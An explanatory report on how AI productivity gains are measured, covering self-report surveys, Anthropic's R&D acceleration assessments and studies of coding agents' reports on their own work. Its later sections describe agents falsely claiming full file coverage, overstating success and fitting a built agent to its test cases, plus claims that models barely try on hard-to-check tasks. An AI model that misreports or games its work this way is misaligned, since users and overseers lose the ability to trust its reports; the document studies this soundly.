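Both answers can be honest and correct, because people do different work when AI makes some of it faster. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website in four hours of a 40-hour week. Without AI, the site would have taken 30 times as long, or 120 hours. Her other 36 hours of work are unchanged, so the same week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, which makes her 3.9 times as fast. But she would never have built the site without AI. If it is worth as much to her as eight hours of her usual work (an invented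 figure), she produced 44 hours' worth of value in 40 hours, or 1.1 times as much as she would have without AI.

A question about speed can also mean two things. The academic is no faster across the tasks she would have done anyway, but 3.9 times as fast across the tasks she actually did. METR suspects that people often answer in the second sense, which exaggerates the benefit when they have taken up work mainly because AI does it quickly. Speed can instead understate the benefit if AI lets someone do valuable work they could not do before. Value is closer to what an employer wants to know, but respondents found it harder to think about.

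METR checked whether the answers were consistent. One of the value questions asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, and another asked how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. Answers to the different questions correlated moderately. METR had worded the third question, about the fraction of value, so that its answers would correspond to those about months. For example, a respondent who answered two months should also have answered half the value. The actual answers differed noticeably from this pattern.

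METR also gave each response points for signs of carelessness and removed ten of the original 359. Only about a third of respondents showed no such signs. The most common problem was shares of working time that added up to 150% or more, much like the estimates of daily activities that add up to more than the 168 hours in a week.

Consistent answers could still be wrong, including those about change over time. Respondents put the value multiple at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. METR points out that 1.3 matches what developers in the first trial believed, but those developers were wrong about their time, so this is only agreement between two sets of beliefs. The 2025 figure also relies on memory, so it has the problems that Conway and Ross found in students' memories of their study skills.

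METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Knowing about the first trial may have made them more realistic, but it could just as well have made them too cautious. They may also do work that benefits less from AI. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, but it had no measurements of anyone's real gain to settle the question.

METR looked closely at the seven people who had answered 10 times or more to at least two of the value questions. It could inspect published work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more because their accounts did not fit its sense of what AI agents could do. One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. The remaining two had given too little information to judge.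 Errors are most likely to show in extreme answers, as with the people who reported 70-hour weeks, so these seven cases are weak evidence of how accurate a typical answer of 1.5 or 2 was.

As another check, METR asked people how much they would give up to keep their AI tools. The median respondent said 29% of a month's salary for a month's access. This fits the claim that the tools are very useful, but the question was also hypothetical. Some people named more than their entire salary, as estimated by METR with the help of an AI model.

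The respondents were also not a representative sample of technical workers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, while its staff and their acquaintances replied far more often. METR recommends that AI companies surveying their employees about research speedups ask about value, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers rather than the employees themselves. It did not test whether managers judge such gains better.

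### What developers produce

Surveys about AI and productivity generally give larger gains than experiments do. Some of the gap may come from differences in the tools rather than exaggeration. METR notes that most of the experiments tested tools from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later, when the tools were better. The only study METR knew of that compared people's estimates with experimental results for the same people and the same quantity was its own trial of early 2025. Other researchers have measured output with records from many more developers, but did not ask those developers for their own estimates.

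One of these studies shows why a developer's answer depends on which part of the work she has in mind. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where developers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared how their activity changed. By the time developers had adopted all three generations of tools, from automatic completion of lines to agents that work unattended, their output had grown as follows:

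| Output | Multiple of what it would have been |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer says that developers reportedly do "in a matter of minutes what used to take an entire day". They could be right about how long it takes to write a piece of code and still publish only slightly more software, because someone has to review the code, combine it with the rest and decide when it is ready.

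Demirer and colleagues describe production as a chain in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human work. To see what this implies, let X be the amount of code, H the human effort at the next stage, and give both equal weight (a simplification):

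output = (½ X⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code (X) and human effort (H) both start at 1, so does output. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output to 1.21. Even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26.

The study contains no self-reports, so it cannot test their accuracy. It is observational, so its results depend on how well the matching worked. It covers mainly public projects and cannot measure code quality directly. Demirer and colleagues did look at whether people used the additional software. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps had broadly risen, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them.

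*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software firm whose technical head announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers and measured each person's AI use from the tools' logs. The average number of pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

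Not all of that rise was due to AI. He and colleagues' preferred estimate, which compared each developer's change with that of coworkers in the same month, was that AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. Other methods, which compared developers only with those who had not yet started using AI, gave about 1.14 and 1.18 times, and the 1.18 estimate was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice. Even when a log records output exactly, what developers would have produced without AI can remain uncertain.

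An official target gives developers a reason to inflate the count, for instance by splitting one change into several. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the load on each reviewer doubled, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and more people approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though this measure would miss many defects. A developer at this firm who said "I submit twice as much as I used to" could be right, but the logs did not measure whether AI had doubled her productivity.

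Heavy use of AI also does not show that someone benefits from it. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code in the contributions of 160,097 developers. Early-career developers used AI the most, but only senior developers had measurable gains. By contrast, a study by He and colleagues found no significant differences between junior and senior engineers at their firm.

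### Reported time savings and Danish pay records

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked workers about their own gains from AI chatbots and linked the answers to official records of the same people. About 25,000 Danes in 11 occupations, including software developers, teachers and office clerks, answered the survey in late 2024. In workplaces that encouraged chatbots, provided them and offered training, 19% said they saved more than an hour a day.

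Humlum and Vestergaard compared how the earnings and hours of chatbot users and non-users changed after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They found no difference over the next two years, and could rule out average effects of more than 2%. Even workers who reported saving more than an hour a day had no detectable gain in earnings. Users earned more than non-users in the same occupation, by about 9% if their employers encouraged chatbots and about 4% if not, but monthly records show that they had already earned more before ChatGPT appeared.

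This result does not refute the reported time savings, because workers can save time on a task without any change in their pay or working hours. A clerk who finishes her letters an hour early may spend that hour on other work, and 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Her employer doesn't have to pay her more for it, and may not know she saved the time. Humlum and Vestergaard, citing Becker and colleagues, mention exaggerated reports as one possible reason for the missing gains, but a worker who really saved an hour a day could have the same pay record as one who only thought she did.

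Humlum and Vestergaard also asked whether chatbots had affected people's earnings, which can be checked against the records. Of the users, 97.7% said they had not. The average effect that users reported was between 0% and 0.5%, depending on their occupation and employer, which is within the range that the records allow. Like the developers, these users were making a counterfactual judgement, but theirs was easier because people see their pay every month and would probably know if they had got a rise for using a chatbot.

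## AI companies' reports of their own acceleration

At AI companies, employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work also serve as safety evidence. If AI makes AI research much faster, dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety precautions to what its models can do, therefore includes a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Outsiders can rarely check whether a company has reached such a threshold. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the available evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

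### Anthropic's staff surveys

In August 2025, Huang and colleagues at Anthropic surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers about how they used its model Claude. Respondents said they used Claude in about 60% of their work and were about 50% more productive because of it. They also said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work that Claude helped with. Huang and colleagues concluded that Claude had increased people's output more than it had cut the time for each task.

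The next two surveys had fewer than 20 participants each. Anthropic reported them in system cards, the documents in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked heavy users how much more productive the model made them and whether it could do an entry-level researcher's whole job. The median productivity estimate was 2 times and the mean was over 3 times, according to wunan on the forum LessWrong, so a few people must have given very large answers. None of the participants thought the model could do the whole job, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automated research.

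Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on this survey when it concluded in its February 2026 Risk Report that the danger from automated research was very low.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey could not support this conclusion. The lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so those who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as those who thought it was 45%. The survey's introduction also described it as a main input to "ruling out or in" a stricter safety level, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities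 "that we don't expect to see". Both could have suggested which answer the company expected.

Five of the 16 employees at first chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted those five, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Following up only on the higher answers can correct mistaken overestimates of the model, but not underestimates. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no.

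METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without anyone credibly reporting that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff on Slack about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with the model as without it, according to gentic.news. A true fourfold gain would be a radical development. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the survey, and that it was unclear what the company meant by the figure or how much it believed it.

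By October, the average estimate had risen to about 12 times among staff with access to the best unreleased model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

| Date | Respondents | Model | Typical reported productivity, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Claude models then in use | 1.5 |
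| Late 2025 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Opus 4.5 | 2 |
| Early 2026 | 16 employees | Opus 4.6 | About 2 |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff | Mythos Preview | About 4 |
| Mid-2026 | Staff polls | Mythos 5 | About 6 |
| October 2026 | Staff polls and interviews | Unreleased model | About 12 |

The questions and respondents changed along with the models, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the October polls very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's.

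### Ratings by the companies' own models

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index based on ratings by its own models rather than employees' estimates. The models read internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated how much of each piece of research work AI had done. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the rating scale, which the research organisation Epoch AI devised. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

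Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic concluded that AI was doing a fast-growing share of its research but was not yet working autonomously.

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, not how fast the work advances. Suppose a team does 100 tasks, none led by AI, and then adds 35 small tasks that are worth doing only because Claude can lead them. Claude now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, although the team does the original 100 exactly as before.

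The ratings also rely on work records that are partly self-reports. An engineer who writes "Claude built this" may be leaving out an afternoon of corrections. The model doing the rating may also give too much credit to work by models, a risk that Anthropic acknowledges, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If this error stayed the same from February to August, it could not explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, so the growth is more believable than the exact share.

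The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. The time such an agent saves depends on how long those interventions take.

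Ramez Naam read both companies' data more sceptically in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI could still have met its definition, which sets a level of ability rather than a rate of improvement, but flat results would be hard to reconcile with the idea that AI research was already speeding itself up.

### Testing for a doubling

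METR had also criticised the February report for treating full automation as the only danger. AI could run all the experiments and greatly speed up progress while people still chose the direction. By August, Anthropic was addressing whether AI had doubled the pace of its research, a question closer to METR's concern.

One way to measure the pace of progress is to combine many benchmark scores into a single number for each model and track how fast it rises. If a company's best score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast. This calculation doesn't require anyone to imagine working without AI, but someone still has to work out how much of the change AI caused.

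Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026 described its research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though Anthropic also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

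In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in that card and at about 1.7 times in the card for the smaller Haiku 5.5.

METR then published an outside assessment based on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This figure was higher than the one in the Haiku card because METR included newer, unreleased models. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

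These figures do not clearly contradict Anthropic's September conclusion. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Whether Anthropic has passed the threshold then depends on whether the policy counts all acceleration or only the part due to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thinks Anthropic has already passed it.

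The estimate also depends on which models and benchmarks are used. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so they may exaggerate progress on messier work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it is.

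METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the public a second judgement from outside the company, but readers cannot check most of its reasoning. METR discloses in the report that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

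### From a faster employee to a faster company

Employees can honestly report gains of 4 or 12 times when their company's progress has only doubled. Suppose a researcher says that AI makes her 4 times as fast, meaning that her 40-hour week of work would have taken 160 hours without it. She has overestimated, and the work would really have taken 120 hours. Half of it is extra work that she would never have done by hand and that contributes nothing to the next model. In 40 hours she has therefore done 60 hours' worth of useful work, or 1.5 times as much as before.

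Her company's progress also depends on computing power for experiments, which AI has not increased. If labour and computing power count equally, progress is the square root of their product, so 1.5 times as much labour from everyone produces √1.5, or about 1.2, times as much progress. With the same proportions, a reported 12-fold gain would mean 4.5 times as much useful work and about 2.1 times as much progress. The proportions are invented, so the closeness to METR's estimate is a coincidence, but the example shows that the two kinds of figure are compatible.

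METR suspects that the choice of tasks inflated the results of Anthropic's surveys. An employee's estimate can also leave out part of the company's gain, for example when agents contribute research that no employee counts as their own.

Bottlenecks also exist within jobs. At Anthropic, human code review became the limiting step once Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes 12 times as fast, while the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 12), or about 1.8, times as fast.

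Thomas Kwa of METR nevertheless argues that the individual gains are large. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day between April and June 2026 as they did in 2021–24. If coding once took half of everyone's time, and each piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding would only let people do twice as much research, which would need only twice as much code. The eightfold increase suggests that other work limits research less than this example assumes, or that much of the code is not needed. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, as Kwa assumes, every model he tries gives a gain of more than 2 times per researcher.

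His argument depends mostly on that assumption, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Among the GitHub developers Demirer and colleagues studied, lines of code grew 17-fold while releases grew by 30%. According to The State of AI, Anthropic itself cautions that lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Those who doubted the staff's estimates did not forecast accurately either. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. The staff polled probably exaggerated the gains by a wide margin, but they were right that the gains were growing.

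### Whether managers would know better

METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about gains in value, because they might give less biased answers than employees describing their own work. It also advises companies to survey enough people. For surveys about what a model can do, METR recommends that companies use neutral wording, describe how long each participant had used the model, and either offer an answer such as "<1% chance" or let participants choose any percentage.

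Managers have some information that their staff lack. They see which projects finished, can compare several people, and know whether a new dashboard changed any decision. This should help them exclude low-value extra work that inflates estimates of speed. But they have not seen the same team do the same work without AI, and they may know less than the team about how long each step took. Much of what managers know may also come from employees' own accounts, in which case the managers' estimates would repeat the employees' errors.

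Expertise alone can't replace this missing comparison. In METR's first trial, outside economists and machine learning experts were further off than the developers, though they were forecasting without any results to look at. Productivity researchers inside a company would be more useful if they had its records and could run experiments.

Managers may have stronger incentives than their staff, and those incentives conflict. A manager who has spent heavily on AI has a reason to report large gains, and so does a company about to go public, as Anthropic was during METR's assessment. But a finding that AI has dramatically accelerated research could bring costly safety obligations. The same manager might therefore give a high figure in a survey about productivity and a low one in a survey about safety thresholds.

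A company could test its managers' judgement by giving a new internal model to randomly chosen teams a month before the others. Managers and the people using the model would estimate its effect on finished work before seeing the comparison. The waiting teams would lose some output, and the comparison would miss effects that teams share, such as competition for the same chips. But it would show whether the managers' estimates were closer to the measured difference than the users' estimates.

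## Coding agents' reports that the work is done

A developer who gives a job to a coding agent depends on its account of the work, much as a manager depends on employees' accounts. The agent works in a loop. Its model generates a command from the request, such as one to open a file or run a test. Software then carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input. The loop continues until the model writes a final message to the user.

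Developers rarely watch each of these steps. As Yang and colleagues point out, many hand over a task, do something else and come back to the report. An agent that continues the work in a later session may also have only a written record of what the first agent did. If the report is wrong, the developer and the later agent may both build on work that doesn't exist.

Agents' reports are easier to check than people's in one respect, because the software keeps a transcript of every action. A researcher can compare an agent's claim that it read all the files with the files the transcript shows it opened.

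### Reviews with unopened files

Smyth and colleagues made this comparison with a set of tests called OverclaimBench. In each of its five tasks, an agent had to review a collection of files and write a one-page brief. The tasks were to audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review the configuration of a cloud system (100), decide whether payment software was ready for release (221), vet mathematical proofs (240) and plan a software team's work for the coming weeks (519).

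Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three tasks involving code. This left 1,140 runs. The eight commercial models ran in their makers' own programs, so the agents worked much as they would for a customer. The agents were asked to report how they had scoped their review, and the requests did not encourage lying. The tasks were also feasible, since even the largest collection took up only 76% of the text that the most limited commercial model could hold at once.

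The rule for counting a file as opened was lenient. A file counted if the model had received, through any tool, at least one line found in no other file. An agent that searched the whole collection for "password" and saw one such line from a file got credit for opening that file. Agents could also pass reading to subagents (further copies of a model that each do part of the job), and the files those opened counted too. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). In 17.8% of the 366 runs with no unopened file, agents covered less than half of the lines.

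Smyth and colleagues then had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sort the 774 incomplete runs. Claude received the agent's final message, any report the agent had saved, and a list of which files the agent had and had not opened.

| How the report dealt with the unopened files | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed full coverage | 409 | 52.8% |
| Left the gap unmentioned | 213 | 27.5% |
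| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported having read all of them in full. An agent can also leave out such a gap without stating anything false. One using GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of them. Agents can report such gaps clearly, however. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and named a large group of unread proofs as the main gap in its review.

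Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falsely claims full coverage or doesn't mention the gap. Among incomplete runs, the share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 made false claims in only 10% of its incomplete runs, the lowest share of any model, but didn't mention the gap in another 66%. Opus 5 always mentioned coverage, but what it wrote was false in 59% of its incomplete runs. Ranking models only by false statements would therefore put Grok-4.6 ahead of Opus 5, although Grok-4.6's users were less likely to learn about unopened files.

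The judging model sorted each incomplete run eight times and gave the same answer every time for 91% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had claimed full coverage or only failed to mention the gap. The judge could still have made the same mistake eight times, and it came from the same company as three of the tested models. The count of 774 incomplete runs doesn't depend on the judge, because a program computed it from the transcripts.

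The percentages do not apply to coding work in general. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections with nested folders partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models.

### Defects in the unread files

An agent might skip files because it can tell they don't matter. To test whether the unopened files mattered, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each collection, such as a billing service that stored full card numbers or a disabled fraud alarm.

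| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.4% |
| Left the gap unmentioned | 42.0% |
| Falsely claimed full coverage | 58.2% |
| Admitted the gap | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file, probably because they had read less. Agents reported 83% of the defects for which they had read all the relevant lines, and only 2% of the others.

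Agents that admitted a gap in their coverage missed the most defects. Admissions were more common in the proof task, where defects were harder to find, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to these agents. Still, an admission is no sign of a thorough review. It is useful because the user learns that the rest still needs checking, whereas a false claim of full coverage gives the user a reason to stop checking.

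A model sometimes gave a false report even after opening the right file. In a separate check, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked whether it was ready to sign off. In some runs, the model approved the proof and described the faulty step as if it were the correct textbook version. It also said that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. A transcript would be evidence that the model had read the file, but not that it had checked the proof.

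### What a claim of completeness is worth

At most 47% of the claims of full coverage were true. Smyth and colleagues counted 409 false claims but do not report how many of the 366 complete runs ended with a claim of full coverage. If all of them did, 366 of 775 claims were true. Since 32% of all runs were complete, such a claim could raise a user's estimate of the probability that a review was complete from 32% to 47% at most.

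This figure is a calculation from pooled data, not a finding of the study. The true figure is probably lower, because some complete runs will have ended without an explicit claim of completion. If 70% of complete runs included one, 39% of the claims were true. If 53% did, the same share as among incomplete runs, a claim was no evidence that the work was done.

Pooling also hides large differences between models:

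| Model | Runs with every file opened | False claims of full coverage | Highest possible share of true claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 32% | 409 | 47% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 34 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 36 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 48 | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 8 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 0% | 22 | 0% |

Grok-4.6 opened every file less often than most models, but its claims of full coverage may have been the most trustworthy because it made so few false ones. This depends on how often it claimed full coverage when it had opened every file, which the counts don't show.

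The result also depends on how often the agent finishes the job. Suppose an agent completes 90% of its reviews on an easier kind of job, always claims full coverage when it does, and falsely claims it in 53% of the rest. By Bayes' rule, about 94% of its claims would be true. The user would be right to trust them, but mainly because the agent usually finishes, since the report raises the probability only from 90% to about 94%.

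### Reports from everyday work

OverclaimBench covers only claims about which files an agent read. Yang and colleagues looked at every claim agents made about their work in 435 reports, sampled from real conversations with developers who had agreed to have their sessions logged and published. They compared each report with the records of the work before it. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established, but not merely because a test was missing.

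Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The 37% is a share of reports, not of individual claims, and a typical report makes several claims. Yang and colleagues later used 2,356 of these claims to test a detector, and the detector's published error rates imply that about a fifth of them were unfaithful.

To find out what kinds of mistakes agents make, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted or corrected. They sorted them into four categories, and some claims belong to more than one:

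| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the work to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | After adding four items to a list of six, an agent reported a total of 14 |
| Faulty explanations | 12.4% | An agent named one component as the cause of silent audio, although its tests had not isolated that component |
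| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a new version was running well, but the health check belonged to the old version |

Most of these agents had done real work. The 225 tests had passed, and the old version was healthy. The errors were in what the agents claimed this work had achieved, so a user who checks only whether the tests passed would miss them. The shares are based on errors that users noticed, and a wrong total in a list is easier to notice than a wrong explanation of a bug.

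Resolving one of these problems took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. Half of the cases took less than six minutes, so a few long ones raise the average. The 12.7 minutes don't include the time users spent discovering the problem or waiting before they replied.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. Two people checked a sample of 200 episodes and accepted 93% as genuine. Of the 16,118 episodes, 22.58% involved an agent misreporting its own work, usually by claiming success too early. This percentage is a share of episodes, not sessions, and one session can contain several episodes.

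The figure is also a share of the problems that developers complained about. Tang and colleagues could not detect cases where a developer quietly fixed the code or never discovered that a report was false. The two studies are not independent, because Yang and colleagues selected their challenged claims from the episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reports, and both studies used sessions from the same public collection.

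Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes became less frequent per user message, but the share that involved misreporting grew. Part of this growth may come from a shift toward command-line sessions, where misreporting made up 27% of episodes, compared with 20% in code editors. Within each type of session, the growth was small enough to be due to chance.

### Claims of completion and admissions of failure

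*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides a check that doesn't rely on complaints. Wang and colleagues asked coding agents to build or improve other AI agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. The coding agents could test their work on some example cases before handing it in, and the researchers later tested it on hidden cases.

They also compared 61 final reports with the agents' transcripts, the files they had delivered and the feedback they had received:

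| Type of report | Reports | Contradicted by the records |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed completion | 40 | 9 |
| Admitted partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

All nine contradicted reports claimed that the work was complete. Qwen3.6, for instance, reported that a web research agent was complete and validated and that all its citations worked. In the feedback from one round earlier, both test cases had scored 5 points out of 100 and no citations had matched. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both example cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

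If the nine contradictions had been distributed at random among the 61 reports, the chance of all nine falling on claims of completion would have been about 1.6%. The uncertainty is greater than this figure suggests, because the reports came from only five models and may not be independent. Even if they were independent, finding no contradictions among 21 admissions would not rule out a true rate as high as 13%.

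The difference between claims and admissions could arise even if agents are no more honest when they admit failure. Most of the agents they built worked badly, so "this is only partly finished" was nearly always safe to write. But the pattern fits the earlier example of an agent that reports "done" for many unfinished jobs, whose admissions were much stronger evidence than its claims. A user can usually act on an admission straight away but needs to check a claim of completion.

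Reports that passed this audit could still give a false impression of the product, because Wang and colleagues did not treat later failure on hidden cases as enough by itself to contradict a report. In 11 runs, the coding agent had built a new agent that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the example cases by the end of development, but these new agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One contained rules written for its two example cases. The coding agent could truthfully have reported a high test score for it while giving the user a program that failed on everything else.

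### Training that rewards apparent success

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes agents that oversell unfinished work, and he characterises them as seeking apparent success. He thinks that training on tasks that reward this behaviour could lead to similar behaviour in real use. Models also seem to him to barely try on very hard-to-check tasks, such as conceptual writing, though he expects this to have partly separate causes. These are his impressions from using the models, not measurements.

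If graders read only the reports, training can reward a false claim of completion over an honest admission that the work is unfinished, even if the agent has no plan to deceive anyone.

Smyth and colleagues also consider an explanation in which the grader makes no mistakes. If the training tasks are so short that agents always finish them, every claim of completion during training is true. A model that learns to report what it did will then get the same scores as one that learns to end every job with "done". Their reports will differ only later, on long and tedious jobs where finishing takes much more work than claiming to have finished. Under this explanation, developers would need to add harder tasks to training, whereas if the grader accepts false reports, they would need to give it access to the transcripts.

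Some evidence supports the idea that training rewards false claims. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training a model for approval made people accept more wrong answers. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed its model o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Tang and colleagues suspect a similar cause for the growing share of misreporting, because tests can reward working code much more easily than they can reward honest reports. But the models and the ways people used them also changed while that share was growing.

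In OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. This makes honest miscounting an unlikely explanation, because if agents were losing track of a few files, false claims should be most common in runs that covered nearly everything.

Imitation could also produce this pattern. People usually write a report after they have finished, so a model that has learned what reports look like may describe a finished job even if the work is incomplete. The model that approved a faulty proof made a similar error when it described the proof it would have expected. To separate imitation from the effect of rewards, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with different graders and compare their reports. Smyth and colleagues did not do this and state that their study does not test whether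 training pressure causes false claims.

### Getting agents to read more

If agents opened every file, they would have no skipped files to hide. Smyth and colleagues tested subagents as a way to achieve this in a further 1,200 runs with six models. They required the agent to use subagents in half of the runs and forbade it in the rest.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
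| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs with unopened files | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports, as a share of those runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46% | 31% |

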